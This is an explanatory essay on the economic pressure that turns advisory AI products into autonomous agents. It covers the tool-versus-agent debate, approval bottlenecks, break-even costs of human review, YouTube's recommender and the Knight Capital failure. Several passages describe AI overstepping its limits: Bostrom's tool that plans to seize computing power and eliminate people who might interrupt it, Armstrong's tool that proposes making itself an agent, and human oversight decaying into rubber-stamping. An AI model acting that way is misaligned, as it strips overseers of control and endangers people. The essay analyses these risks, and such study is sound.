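# Why AI products sold for prediction and advice tend to become autonomous agents, and whether sellers could hold back

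## What separates a prediction-only product from an agent

A prediction-only product is artificial intelligence (AI) software that gives predictions, answers or suggestions and leaves every action to a person. An agent chooses an action, executes it, observes the result and continues, without a person approving each step. The same AI model can often be used in either. Since 2012, writers on the risks of AI have argued over whether prediction-only products could remain competitive with agents. They care because a person can catch a bad suggestion before acting on it, whereas an agent's mistake can take effect before anyone has seen it.

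Suppose a traveller in Leeds has to be in London by noon on Friday and wants to pay less than £60. One system could estimate the chance of delay for each morning train, such as a 20% chance that the 8.15 runs more than ten minutes late. A second could weigh such estimates against the fares and recommend the 7.45. A third could also enter the traveller's name, card and seat preference in the booking form, stopping at the payment button. A fourth could pay without stopping, try a second card if the first payment failed, and send the traveller a confirmation. All four use much the same knowledge of trains, but each leaves the traveller less to do than the one before. The traveller therefore has fewer chances to notice a mistake, such as a ticket for the wrong Friday.

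### Predictor, tool, oracle and agent

The delay estimator is a predictor, which is a system whose output is an estimate of what is true or what comes next, such as a probability, a label or the next words of a text. The term describes only the system's output. If a railway connected the estimator to a program that rebooks passengers automatically, the estimator would still be a predictor, but it would be part of a product that acts.

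The recommender ranks actions as well as estimating facts, and it fits the term tool AI, which Karnofsky (2012) introduced in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* for AI that works out and displays options but does not carry them out. Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, defined it through two short programs. Both can use the same code to calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a fixed set of data D. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely effects of A and other actions that score well, while the agent executes A. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores routes and shows the best one to a driver, who decides whether to take it. Programmers can choose either ending if they can separate the calculation from what follows it, and he thought this separation was possible in nearly all modern software.

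To the user, an oracle looks much like a tool. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that can act on the world only by answering questions, and *Oracle AI*, a glossary entry on the online forum LessWrong, reserves the term for systems of superhuman intelligence. Karnofsky kept tools and oracles apart. He said that writers on oracles pictured an AI with its own goal, which its makers either confine or design carefully enough that it answers helpfully, while a tool has no goal at all. The distinction is not firm. In the discussion under Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* (2012), one commenter suggested that an oracle's goal outlasts the particular question, whereas a tool just reports what scores highest, but doubted whether the distinction was coherent. Either system returns text and a person acts on it, so a company could sell either as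 a prediction-only product.

The form-filler is harder to classify. It is prediction-only as long as its output is a draft and nothing takes effect until the traveller presses the button. The traveller is then a human in the loop, a person who must approve or execute each action before it takes effect. But suppose the system reached the form by clicking through six pages of the railway's website, reading each page before choosing the next click. It is then an agent, because it has executed a series of actions that nobody approved, and the traveller controls only the purchase.

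Companies draw the line less carefully. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reports that the term "agent" still has no standard definition, and compares the wording of two leading developers. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which describes a service to a customer. Anthropic defines them by control, as systems in which the language model directs its own process and its own use of tools. Russell and Norvig's older textbook definition, cited in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which would include a thermostat.

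The programmer Simon Willison avoided the word "agent" for years because he considered it a buzzword. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) settled on defining it as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". His definition is the most useful of these for telling products apart, because it describes a mechanism one can look for.

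### How a text predictor becomes an agent

A language model is a program that computes which token, a word or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a text. It generates longer text by sampling a token, adding it to the text and repeating the computation. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in enormous amounts of existing writing. At that stage it is only a predictor, and its output has no effect until a person or another program reads it.

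An agent loop supplies a reader that acts. It is software that feeds a model's output to programs as commands and returns the results to the model, repeatedly, until a task ends. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the one inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. With the train ticket in place of a coding task, the same sequence would run like this:

1. The software assembles a prompt. It contains the traveller's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools (here a timetable search, a seat reservation and a payment function), with the format for calling each.
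2. The software sends the prompt to the model. The output that comes back is either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a line that names the timetable search and gives "Leeds, London, Friday, before 12:00".
3. If the output is a tool call, the software executes it.
4. The software appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The text now includes a list of trains and fares, and a fitting continuation is a call that reserves a seat on the 7.45.
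5. The cycle repeats until an output contains no tool call, only a message such as "Your ticket is booked". Control then returns to the traveller.

In both a prediction-only product and an agent, the model continues a text. If it writes "Buy the 7.45", a person reading that receives advice, while a payment program reading it makes the purchase.

A single request may set off hundreds of tool calls in this loop, Bolin writes, and each one lengthens the prompt. Because a model can take in only so much text at once, Codex replaces an overlong history with a shorter version and continues. The repetition matters as much as the tools. *What is an agent?*, an essay on agent design, separates read tools, which observe the world, from write tools, which change it, and describes a natural cycle in which the model observes, makes a change and checks the result. When the payment failed, a program that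 stopped without checking the result of its payment command would have left the traveller without a ticket or a warning.

### Degrees of autonomy

Agents differ in how much they do between human interventions. Engineers had scales for this long before language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely, and the familiar levels of driving automation also descend from it. For AI agents, Feng and colleagues define five levels by the role left to the user, and they call the systems at all five levels agents. Below, "agent" refers only to systems at level 2 or higher, since level 2 is where the system first executes steps that no person has approved individually.

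| Level | Role of the user | The train request at this level | Agent in the narrower sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The traveller plans and searches; the system suggests trains when asked and executes nothing without approval | No |
| 2 | Collaborator | The two share a plan; the system compares fares while the traveller looks for a hotel, and the traveller can take over at any moment | Yes |
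| 3 | Consultant | The system plans and executes, and checks with the traveller about preferences such as an earlier arrival | Yes |
| 4 | Approver | The system stops only for obstacles it cannot get past and for actions that need a sign-off, such as the payment | Yes |
| 5 | Observer | The system buys the ticket; the traveller can read a log or use an emergency off-switch | Yes |

Product names are a poor guide to the level. Feng and colleagues place "copilot" assistants at level 1, where the user is the operator, and OpenAI's Operator, a product that works a web browser, at level 2, where the user is a collaborator. They also warn that a level 4 user who has stopped paying attention may approve whatever appears on the screen, in which case the human is formally in the loop but contributes nothing.

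These levels measure how little the user is involved, which is only part of what people mean by an agent. A program whose only tool is a calculator could run unattended all day, and Feng and colleagues would call it highly autonomous but with little agency, meaning the capacity to form and carry out an intention. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) treats agency as a matter of degree and ties it to four characteristics. A system has more agency when its instructions specify less about how to reach the goal, when its actions affect the world more directly, without a human in between, when it behaves more as if built to achieve a measurable objective, and when its decisions depend more on one another over time. On this account, many factory robots are highly autonomous but lack agency, because they repeat their work within strict confines.

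Their own example is a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, opens the papers and takes the notes. A more agentic system is given only the topic and goes through the sources without further help. By the loop test, the second system is an agent even though it delivers only a written answer, because it chooses and runs its own searches and uses the results to decide what to do next. But it has little power to change anything, so a buyer might reasonably fear it less than an agent that can make payments.

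Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the system is. They illustrate this by describing how one model, given the same tools and request, would behave at each of their five levels of autonomy. Users also influence how much autonomy a system has. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of millions of interactions, found that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, was working for longer without intervention.

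### Three places where a restriction can apply

A developer who wants to keep a product prediction-only can set that limit in the model's training, in the product's design, or in the terms for customers who build on the model.

In training, developers choose what to reward. Prediction training rewards a match with the text or the fact that actually came next. In reinforcement learning, a system takes actions in an environment and receives a numerical reward that depends on what happens, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more frequent. For a language model, the actions can be tool calls, and the reward can depend on whether the ticket ended up in the traveller's inbox. A developer could still build an agent without reinforcement learning, though it would be clumsier. Chan and colleagues note that reinforcement learning is only one way to construct agents and that general-purpose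 models had already managed planning tasks. They also warn that, depending on the training procedure, even a simple predictor can come to shift its users' interests instead of getting better at predicting them.

At the product level, the limit is in the software around the model. An early version of Codex had three approval settings, "suggest", "auto-edit" and "full-auto". *OpenAI Codex CLI, how does it work?* explains that when the model's output contained a command, the program checked the setting to see whether to run it at once or wait for the user's confirmation. The model and the loop were the same under all three settings, so changing one setting may be enough to remove this kind of limit. According to Bolin, the approval mode can even change during a conversation, in which case Codex adds a message with the new permissions to the prompt and continues.

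Customers are the hardest to hold to a restriction. Developers sell access to their models through an API (application programming interface), which lets another company's software send in text and get the output back, and that company can write its own loop. Users can also extend a finished product. Codex accepts tools that users add, and Bolin points out that its sandbox, the barrier that limits which files and networks a command can reach, covers only the command tool that Codex itself provides, so the added tools need their own safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges that model providers have limited visibility into what their customers build, and that it has no reliable way to link separate requests into one session of an agent's work. If a customer describes its tools in ordinary text, an agent's traffic may look much like a chatbot's.

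A limit in one place is therefore little evidence of limits in the others. A travel company could rent a model trained only to predict text and build a ticket-buying agent around it. Another developer might train a model intensively to complete tasks, then release it as a chat window with no tools, so that it can only give the traveller recommendations. A third could keep its own app strictly advisory while its API customers build products that act without a person's approval. In each case, "Our AI only makes suggestions" would be true of some part of the system but would omit the part that matters to someone worried about agents.

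The limits also differ in how hard they are to remove. A user can change an approval setting in seconds and a programmer can write a basic loop in an afternoon, but a model that handles tools badly may need more training before anybody would trust it to make purchases. None of these limits is much of a barrier to a company that already has a capable model and a reason to build an agent. Whether it has such a reason depends on its customers and rivals.

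## The argument that agents outcompete tools

According to the economic argument, agents will displace prediction-only products because buyers gain more from agents, and sellers who don't offer them will lose out to competitors. The argument grew out of a dispute about safety. Early discussions of tool AI were mainly about whether it would be less dangerous than an agent, and only secondarily about whether people would keep buying it.

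### The first exchanges, 2011 and 2012

Karnofsky worked out his proposal a year before he published it. People had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of very powerful AI, and in May 2011 he put his doubts to one of its supporters, the programmer Jaan Tallinn. In the emails that make up most of Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), Karnofsky wrote a short program for a "Google Maps AGI", an artificial general intelligence that works like a route planner. The program predicts the outcome of each action on a list from a fixed set of data, scores the outcomes against what the user asked for, and on its last line reports the action with the best score.

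Tallinn asked whether it would be trivial to add a "main loop" that repeatedly queried the predictor in pursuit of a goal. Karnofsky answered "Probably though not definitely". Tallinn also asked whether, if several such systems existed, the groups running them would be under enormous pressure to cut idle time, such as time spent waiting for human input. Karnofsky agreed that they would, but thought it hardly mattered, because the first unscrupulous person to switch on such a system could use it to develop superweapons and take control of the world before any rival caught up. His answer depends on a single sudden breakthrough. Since then, several companies have improved similar systems over many years, which gives the pressure Tallinn described plenty of time to take effect.

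The two men also had different expectations of users. Karnofsky told Tallinn that people use software only for advice until they are very confident that it is safe to connect it to anything. He said Google Maps would not drive anyone's car unless the owner connected the car to it, which he called "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". By the end of the correspondence, he thought they disagreed less about computers than about social science, particularly about how people were likely to use a given sort of AI.

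Karnofsky made the proposal public in a 2012 essay, which included two short programs, one for the tool and one for the agent. He also considered an objection he called "race for power", that people would build agents to outrun other teams. He replied that conventional wisdom considers it extremely dangerous to let a computer act in the world before being sure that it will help. A programmer who ignored this out of greed would also ignore any safety theory the Singularity Institute might produce, he argued, so the sensible remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This may be sound advice to donors, but he concedes that some people would launch agents. He also portrays them as reckless seekers of power, when they are more likely to be ordinary firms selling a slightly more convenient service, such as train booking.

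The institute's best-known researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, answered the same year with *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, which is mostly about safety. He argued that a system which explains plans to people has to model those people, that small errors in how programmers specify a good explanation could have terrible results, and that building such a system would take much the same skills as building an agent. But in one paragraph he disputed Karnofsky's premise that most software advises. A computer reallocates its memory without asking anyone, a car adjusts its own fuel mixture, and a factory robot moves its arm instead of flashing lights on a worker's bracelet to suggest a motion. People notice the programs that consult them and overlook the rest. Yudkowsky wrote that designers generally weigh the drawbacks of human advice against its benefits and more often than not leave it out.

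His examples support a narrower conclusion than the one he drew. Most of them are small, frequent actions that nobody would want to approve one at a time, so they are weak evidence about actions like a bank transfer. Still, he had changed the question from what reasonable people find tempting to what is gained and lost when a human makes the decision. A commenter in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a discussion thread about the essay, argued along similar lines, listing driverless cars, autopilots, guided missiles and pacemakers as cases in which speed and capability had already led people to hand over control. The commenter predicted that tools would not remain mere tools for long.

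### Bostrom, Gwern and Drexler

In chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* (2014), which discusses oracles and tools, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that nobody could write a special-purpose program for every job in a modern economy, because some of the jobs would change before the work was finished. Software that could learn new jobs by itself would therefore have a great advantage. This is an economic argument for general systems over narrow ones, but a general system could still be sold as an adviser.

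Bostrom argued that tools themselves could be dangerous because of how they would find their answers. A programmer who cannot spell out a method may give the software a criterion of success and let it search for a solution. If the search is powerful enough, the software may begin to plan how to conduct it. Bostrom imagined a plan that starts by acquiring more computing power and eliminating people who might interrupt. He concluded that it could be better to build an agent deliberately, because programmers could then more easily see which criteria determined its behaviour.

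Karnofsky had also changed his mind. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), a post for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he recalled once guessing that AI experts must have strong reasons for being unconcerned about the risks, and that the difference between tools and agents was a good candidate for one. After getting to know the field better, he no longer believed that the experts had strong reasons. He did not say that the distinction itself was mistaken.

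The pseudonymous essayist Gwern gives the fullest statement of the economic argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, published in 2016 and since expanded. Gwern argues that agents will be better than tools at getting things done, which gives them an economic advantage, and also better at learning and inference, because a system that can act can choose what to learn from. If both claims are true, people who use only tools will lose to people who use agents, and any agreement to stay with tools will be unstable.

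Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, took the opposite view of the market in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). In Gwern's summary, Drexler accepts that agency has benefits but still expects narrow tools to win economically. Drexler sees general ability as coming from a large collection of specialised services, including services that develop new ones. If that development became quick and cheap, Bostrom's point about the time it takes to write special-purpose software would be much weaker. But a specialised service can act within its speciality, as a payment service does when it makes payments, so the traveller from Leeds might end up with half a dozen small agents instead of one large one.

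Despite its similar title, Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* makes a separate argument, which concerns the plans a tool would propose and would apply even to a monopolist. Suppose a tool has to find the best plan for reaching some goal with the resources its owner controls. One of those resources is the tool itself, which is clever and fast. For almost any goal, then, a very good plan would be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and the cleverer the tool, the better this plan becomes. The conversion need not be explicit. It might be a side effect of the plan, or the plan might get people to consult the tool constantly and always do as it recommends.

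One commenter objected that a tool told to make a million paperclips and then stop would have no reason to create an agent that never stops. Armstrong replied that telling a tool to suggest a plan and stop doesn't limit what the plan contains. Others pointed out that the argument needs a tool able to reason about its own software, and that no existing product had behaved this way. The economic argument doesn't need these assumptions. Even if a tool never proposes creating an agent, its owner may add a loop that turns the tool into one because the result sells better.

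### The argument in five premises

None of these writers set the economic argument out step by step, but their texts contain all of its parts:

1. Buyers want outcomes, not advice.
2. As AI speeds up the rest of a task, human approval becomes the bottleneck.
3. Human checks add less as the AI improves.
4. The gain from removing the check exceeds the cost of the extra errors.
5. Competition punishes sellers who abstain.

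### Outcomes and advice

Gwern supports the first premise with examples of what people want. They want to find one particular photograph, and don't care about a low error rate on a standard set of test images. They want to reach their destination without driving, and good directions are only a substitute for that. On this view, people buy advice only when nobody will sell them the result.

Often, though, people do not know which result they want until they see the options. Karnofsky's map user looks at a route, dislikes it and changes a setting. The traveller might notice that the 9.15 costs half as much as the 7.45 and ask to move the meeting. An agent that bought the best ticket for a noon arrival would fulfil the request but miss the better choice. For some purchases, such as a holiday or a house, choosing is a large part of what people want.

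Advocates of agents have two replies to the objection that many people prefer to choose for themselves. First, Gwern notes that preferences differ and that some people will inevitably choose agents, so sellers will have customers for them. Second, an agent can present options and wait for a decision, so a buyer who likes to choose loses little by buying one. The case for agents is strongest for chores whose result a person can describe beforehand and recognise afterwards, like paying an invoice or renewing a parking permit.

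### Approval as the bottleneck

For the second premise Gwern turns to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a whole process gains when one part of it gets faster. Let *h* be the share of the original time that people take, and suppose that AI does everything else *k* times as fast as before. The whole task then goes

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*)

times as fast. As *k* grows, the second term in the bracket shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/*h*. If people take half the time of a task, a perfect and instantaneous AI at most doubles its speed. If they take a tenth of the time, the limit is tenfold.

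| How much faster AI does its part | Overall speed-up if people take half the original time | Overall speed-up if people take a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 5.3 times |
| 100 times | 1.98 times | 9.2 times |
| Instantaneous | 2 times | 10 times |

The pressure to remove the person therefore increases as the AI gets faster. If a ten-hour job ends with a one-hour review by a manager, dropping the review saves only a tenth of the time. If AI does the other nine hours of work in 54 minutes, the review takes more than half of the total time, and dropping it makes the job about twice as fast. If AI does that work in five and a half minutes, the review takes nearly all of the time, and dropping it makes the job about twelve times as fast.

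However, Amdahl's law describes the delay on a single task, and many buyers care more about how much gets done in a week. A manager can approve ten drafts in an afternoon while the AI prepares the next ten, and a firm with too many drafts for one manager can hire a second. Some delays are also unrelated to approval. If a supplier takes six days to deliver a part, saving an hour before the order goes out helps little.

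A firm can hire more reviewers to reduce the delay, but their wages can be just as strong a reason to do without them. In Gwern's example, the American military drone programme grew so quickly that the air force struggled to recruit and keep enough people to oversee the aircraft, and there were signs that operational pressure was slowly turning human control into rubber-stamping. A firm could also save money by having its managers check only one draft in twenty, but the product would then be an agent, because the other nineteen would take effect without anyone's approval. The second premise generally holds where speed is worth money and approval is the slowest step. Gwern gives the example of a trading firm, where if a person took up half the decision time, a faster algorithm could at most double the overall speed.

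### What a human check adds

A reviewer who sees few mistakes has few to correct, and may also get worse at spotting them. Gwern expects human reviewers to lose their skills until they make more mistakes than they correct. He points out that human error now causes the overwhelming majority of airline accidents, and says it is unclear whether a human pilot makes a flight safer on balance. Accident statistics are weaker evidence than they seem, because they count the crashes pilots cause but not the ones they prevent.

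Even attentive reviewers may be unable to evaluate an AI's suggestions. Yudkowsky illustrated this with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, whose full reason for recommending a pawn move is a tree of billions of possible sequences of moves. If an AI proposed a DNA sequence and predicted that the resulting protein would cure cancer, people might be unable to check even that the protein would fold as described. Their review would then be a weak check, because they could only approve the suggestion on trust or reject it.

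In many tasks, however, checking an answer is far easier than finding it. The traveller can see in seconds whether a ticket is for the right Friday. A person may also have information the system lacks, such as that the meeting has moved to Birmingham, and a better model would not remove that advantage. These are good reasons to expect human checks to stay useful in some work long after AI has become better than people at doing it.

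But software can also perform a simple, mechanical check. At any hour, a program can compare the date on a ticket with the date in a request. Missing information is harder to deal with, although a buyer can give the agent access to a calendar and an inbox. That access makes the agent better informed, but it also means the agent can damage more when it makes a mistake.

If the third premise is true, it also weakens the safety case for tools. Karnofsky wanted a person to review each plan before anyone acted on it. When people approve whatever appears on the screen, a prediction-only product gives them little protection, so they lose little safety by switching to an agent.

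### The break-even loss

A buyer who drops human review saves the reviewer's time but accepts more errors. The break-even loss is the loss per error at which a review costs as much as it saves. Suppose a review costs $20 and cuts the share of tasks that go wrong from 3% to 1%. Over 100 tasks the buyer spends $2,000 and avoids two errors, so the reviews save money only if an error costs more than $1,000. That is far more than the cost of a train ticket for the wrong day, but far less than the cost of sending a month's payroll to the wrong accounts. In general, if *c* is the cost of a review, *p* the error rate without it and *q* the error rate with it, the break-even loss is *c*/(*p* − *q*).

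The break-even loss rises as the AI improves. If the error rate without review falls to 0.3% and the reviewer still catches two errors out of three, each review prevents a tenth as many errors as before, and the break-even loss is $10,000. If the reviewer has also become careless and catches just one in three, it is $20,000. Delay raises it too: in the original example, if waiting for approval costs the buyer another $30 per task, it goes from $1,000 to $2,500. If reviewers add more errors than they remove, as Gwern expects they eventually will, no loss is large enough to justify paying for them.

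This standard differs from the one Karnofsky had in mind when he told Tallinn that people wait until they are very confident. A system that gets three tasks in a hundred wrong does not inspire much confidence, but if each error costs the buyer $200, errors cost an average of $6 per task, and the buyer is still better off skipping a $20 review.

Rare disasters are the main difficulty for the fourth premise. Suppose one task in 100,000 would end in a $5 million loss that a reviewer would have prevented. That risk alone makes the review worth $50 per task, two and a half times its price, yet a firm could run the agent for a year without discovering the risk. Many losses can also occur at once if a single fault or hacker affects every copy of an agent. Gwern lists both fears, along with legal regulation, among the things that may slow or stop the adoption of agents.

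Other people may also bear part of the loss. If an error does $1,500 of damage but only $600 of it falls on the buyer, the buyer will drop a review whose total benefit to everyone exceeded its cost. This makes agents more likely to spread, so it doesn't weaken the economic argument, but it means agents could outcompete tools while leaving people as a whole worse off.

Buyers can avoid much of the danger by requiring approval only for actions that could do serious harm, such as large payments. Karnofsky suggested something similar for data gathering, where a tool could skip human review of particular steps once it was clear that those steps worked. Selective approval saves most of the reviewing work, but someone has to know in advance which actions are dangerous, and the resulting system is still an agent, with a person involved at a few steps.

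### Competition between sellers

The last premise is that a company selling only advice may lose business when its rivals sell agents. Its customers may fall behind competitors that use agents, and then either change supplier or have less money to spend. Gwern expects both free markets and armed forces to penalise a lack of agency, and concludes that buyers will systematically prefer agents unless the agents are considerably worse. Some buyers may therefore still prefer tools, because an agent that does a job quickly but unreliably may be considerably worse than good advice.

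In the 2012 discussion thread, one reader compared agents to the atomic bomb, which the reader said scientists were bound to build once they knew it was possible. Another replied that, as far as anyone knew, nobody had built cobalt bombs or nuclear weapons able to crack a planet, but found little comfort in this. Such weapons need enormous infrastructure and political will, the second reader explained, whereas an agent might need only powerful enough computers and the knowledge of how to make one. The first reader added that destroying the planet would benefit nobody, while AI seemed to offer something immensely valuable.

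A better objection is that competitive pressure toward agents does not guarantee their adoption. Gwern allows that regulation and fear of disaster may stop adoption in some places, and claims only that "the pressure will always be there". A law that kept a person in charge of a decision for thirty years would let companies that sell advice stay in business for that long, however strong the pressure to automate the decision. Competition also does less harm to a company whose customers cannot easily switch, or whose income comes mostly from something else. Without such protection, rival developers might each release agents for fear that another will do so first, even if they would all prefer a world without agents.

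### Whether acting also improves learning

Gwern's second claim is that agents will be more intelligent than tools. He uses "action" broadly, to include a system's choices about which data to learn from, how long to work on a hard input and which experiment to run next. The possible gain shows up in a standard toy problem in machine learning, where a learner has to find the point on a line that separates two kinds of example. With randomly chosen examples, it needs a number roughly proportional to 1/ε to bring its error down to ε. If it can choose each example itself, it can repeatedly request the label of the point in the middle of the stretch that remains uncertain, and the number grows only with log(1/ε). For an error of one in a thousand, it then needs about ten examples instead of something like a thousand. Other skills are almost impossible to learn from passive data. A million random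 movements of a robot arm might include no successful grip, so a system trained on a recording of them would have no successes to learn from, while a system that controls the arm can try its best guess, observe the result and improve on it.

Gwern adds what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent is never worse than the best tool. Agents are a superset of tools, because an agent can always act as a tool by doing nothing except communicating. It then performs as well as the tool where actions don't help, and can perform better where they do. For this to hold, the agent must have enough data to learn to stop acting where action is useless. Where action is useful, it must look far enough ahead for the benefits to outweigh the losses from exploring. Gwern also admits that such systems are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train. These are serious obstacles for a company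 with a budget and a deadline. The proof also compares only the best possible agent and tool, so it doesn't settle which of two existing products a buyer should choose.

Even if the second claim is true, it doesn't follow that companies will sell agents. Many of the actions Gwern describes take place during training or inside a single calculation, and a developer can use all of these and still sell the result as an adviser.

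The computer scientist Boaz Barak disputes the claim. He argues that a model's intelligence comes from the computation used to build it, and that training to predict static data is a very hard use of that computation to improve on. Nobody could train a model through trillions of steps if it had to take an action and wait for a reward after each one. By his estimate, 99.9% of the computation behind a stock-trading agent built on GPT-4 would go into the predictor, and the rest into the layers of adaptation that turn it into an agent. Developers have since put much more computation into reinforcement learning, so the predictor's share is probably smaller today.

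Barak does not dispute the economic argument. He does not claim that restricting AI to tools could deliver the same economic benefits, and he expects people to build agents that write code and execute trades. His account even strengthens the commercial temptation to build agents. If nearly all of the cost of an agent is in the predictor, then a company that sells a predictor has already paid for most of an agent, and a customer who rents the predictor can turn it into an agent by writing a loop.

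Later writers on AI risk have kept both of Gwern's themes. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect systems that make and carry out plans. They are useful, the most efficient training methods may produce them, and planning may emerge as a by-product of sophistication in systems that nobody meant to be agents. He puts the probability of strong incentives to build such systems at 80%, assuming they become feasible. Chan and colleagues (2023) list both profit and military advantage as incentives, so a developer who ignored the market might still face military demand for agents.

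## Recommendation, trading, chess and navigation before language models

Long before language-model agents existed, companies were choosing between software that advises and software that acts. Video recommendation, share trading, chess and driving directions each bear on different premises of the economic argument, and in some of these markets people still take much of the action themselves.

### YouTube's switch to reinforcement learning

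An earlier YouTube recommender system predicted which video a viewer would watch next. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes how Google's engineers used reinforcement learning to train a newer one to choose videos. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* cites the change as a case of an agent replacing a tool.

Suppose a viewer is equally likely to click on a two-minute cookery clip and on the first episode of a cookery series. A system that only predicts the next click will score them equally. If the series tends to keep people watching for another hour, a system rewarded for viewing time will learn to recommend the series.

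Chen and colleagues treat each recommendation as an action. A neural network condenses the viewer's history into a list of numbers, the state *s*, and gives each of several million videos *a* a probability π(*a*|*s*) of being recommended. A recommendation that the viewer ignores earns nothing, while a click earns a reward that depends on what the viewer then does. Adding up the rewards over the next four to ten hours gives a total, *R*. The training method, called REINFORCE, then adjusts the network in the direction

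*R* ∇ log π(*a*|*s*),

where ∇ log π(*a*|*s*) is the adjustment that would make the same recommendation more likely next time. A recommendation that led to a long evening of videos therefore gets a bigger push than one that led to a single clip.

The engineers could not let the system try out videos at random, because viewers would have received inappropriate recommendations. It had to learn mostly from records of what earlier systems had recommended, which were skewed towards the videos those systems favoured. Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with ten imaginary videos worth 1 to 10 points and an older system that favoured the worst ones. By their formula, a system trained on those records without correction would recommend the best video less than 5% of the time. They correct for the skew by multiplying each example by π/β, where π is the probability that the new system would make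 the recommendation and β is the estimated probability that the older systems would have made it. If the new system would recommend a video 2% of the time and the old ones did so 1% of the time, the example counts double. With this correction, training settled on the best video.

A second correction is needed because YouTube shows a whole page of videos, and a system that puts all its probability on one favourite wastes the rest of the page. Chen and colleagues therefore also multiply each adjustment by *K*(1 − π)^(*K*−1), where *K* is the number of videos on the page and π is the probability the system gives to the video. With *K* = 16, this factor is close to 16 for a video the system rarely recommends. It falls to about 0.56 when the video's probability reaches 20%, and training then concentrates on other videos.

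The engineers tested each change on live traffic:

| Change | Viewing time | Number of videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Some random variation in recommendations, with the results used in training | +0.07% | Not given |
| Correction for lopsided records | No significant change | +0.53% |
| Correction for showing a page of videos | +0.85% | −0.16% |

When they later set *K* back to 1, which removes the page correction, viewing time fell by 0.66%. These percentages are small, but the service has billions of users.

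Each test compared two versions of the new system that had the same reward function, so none compared reinforcement learning with the older next-video predictor. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that each improved version became the baseline for the next test, so the gains can't be summed. The evidence for the switch itself is a remark the YouTube paper's lead author made in a 2019 talk, calling it "the largest single launch improvement in YouTube for two years", as quoted in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The speaker explained that the system could "lead the users toward a different state" instead of recommending familiar content. This is a strong endorsement from someone with access to the data, but it doesn't include a figure.

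*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) still builds on this method, and the system it describes can also learn only from records that other systems have produced.

If YouTube is the buyer, the case supports the first premise, that buyers want outcomes. YouTube wants people to keep watching, and predicting their next click is only a means to that. The case also fits Gwern's claim that systems do better when they learn from the consequences of their actions. But it offers little evidence about removing human approval. Nobody at YouTube approved recommendations one by one under either system, and viewers still choose what to watch from a list of suggestions. Although the new model is trained as an agent, it is only one of many that nominate videos for a separate program to rank.

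### Trading and Knight Capital

A trading program might predict that a share will be worth a cent more in ten milliseconds. A person needs around 200 milliseconds to react to a signal, so the opportunity is gone before a trader can approve the purchase. If the program takes one millisecond to decide, the trader accounts for more than 99% of the delay. Hiring more traders wouldn't help, because each trade would still have to wait for one of them. The second premise, that approval becomes the bottleneck, is therefore very hard to dispute in high-frequency trading, where firms compete on short-lived price differences.

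*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes a failure at the American broker Knight Capital. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying most of the findings. The firm handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, and a program called SMARS sent many of its orders to the exchanges. SMARS divided a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them wherever shares were available, without forecasting prices or having a person approve each one.

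In 2003 Knight stopped using a function of SMARS called Power Peg, but left the code on its servers. Two years later it moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In late July 2012 Knight installed new software for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the software to only seven of the eight servers, and no second technician checked the work.

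From about 8.01 on 1 August, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9.30. The eighth server then started sending orders to the exchanges and kept sending them after customers had received their shares. In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second.

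Senior staff saw a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts when the market opened. However, the monitoring program gave no automatic warnings, did not display the account's $2 million limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. While looking for the fault, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers then began running Power Peg as well. By the time the orders stopped, Knight had accidentally bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, an average of $10 million a minute. Within a year, its parent company had merged with another trading firm.

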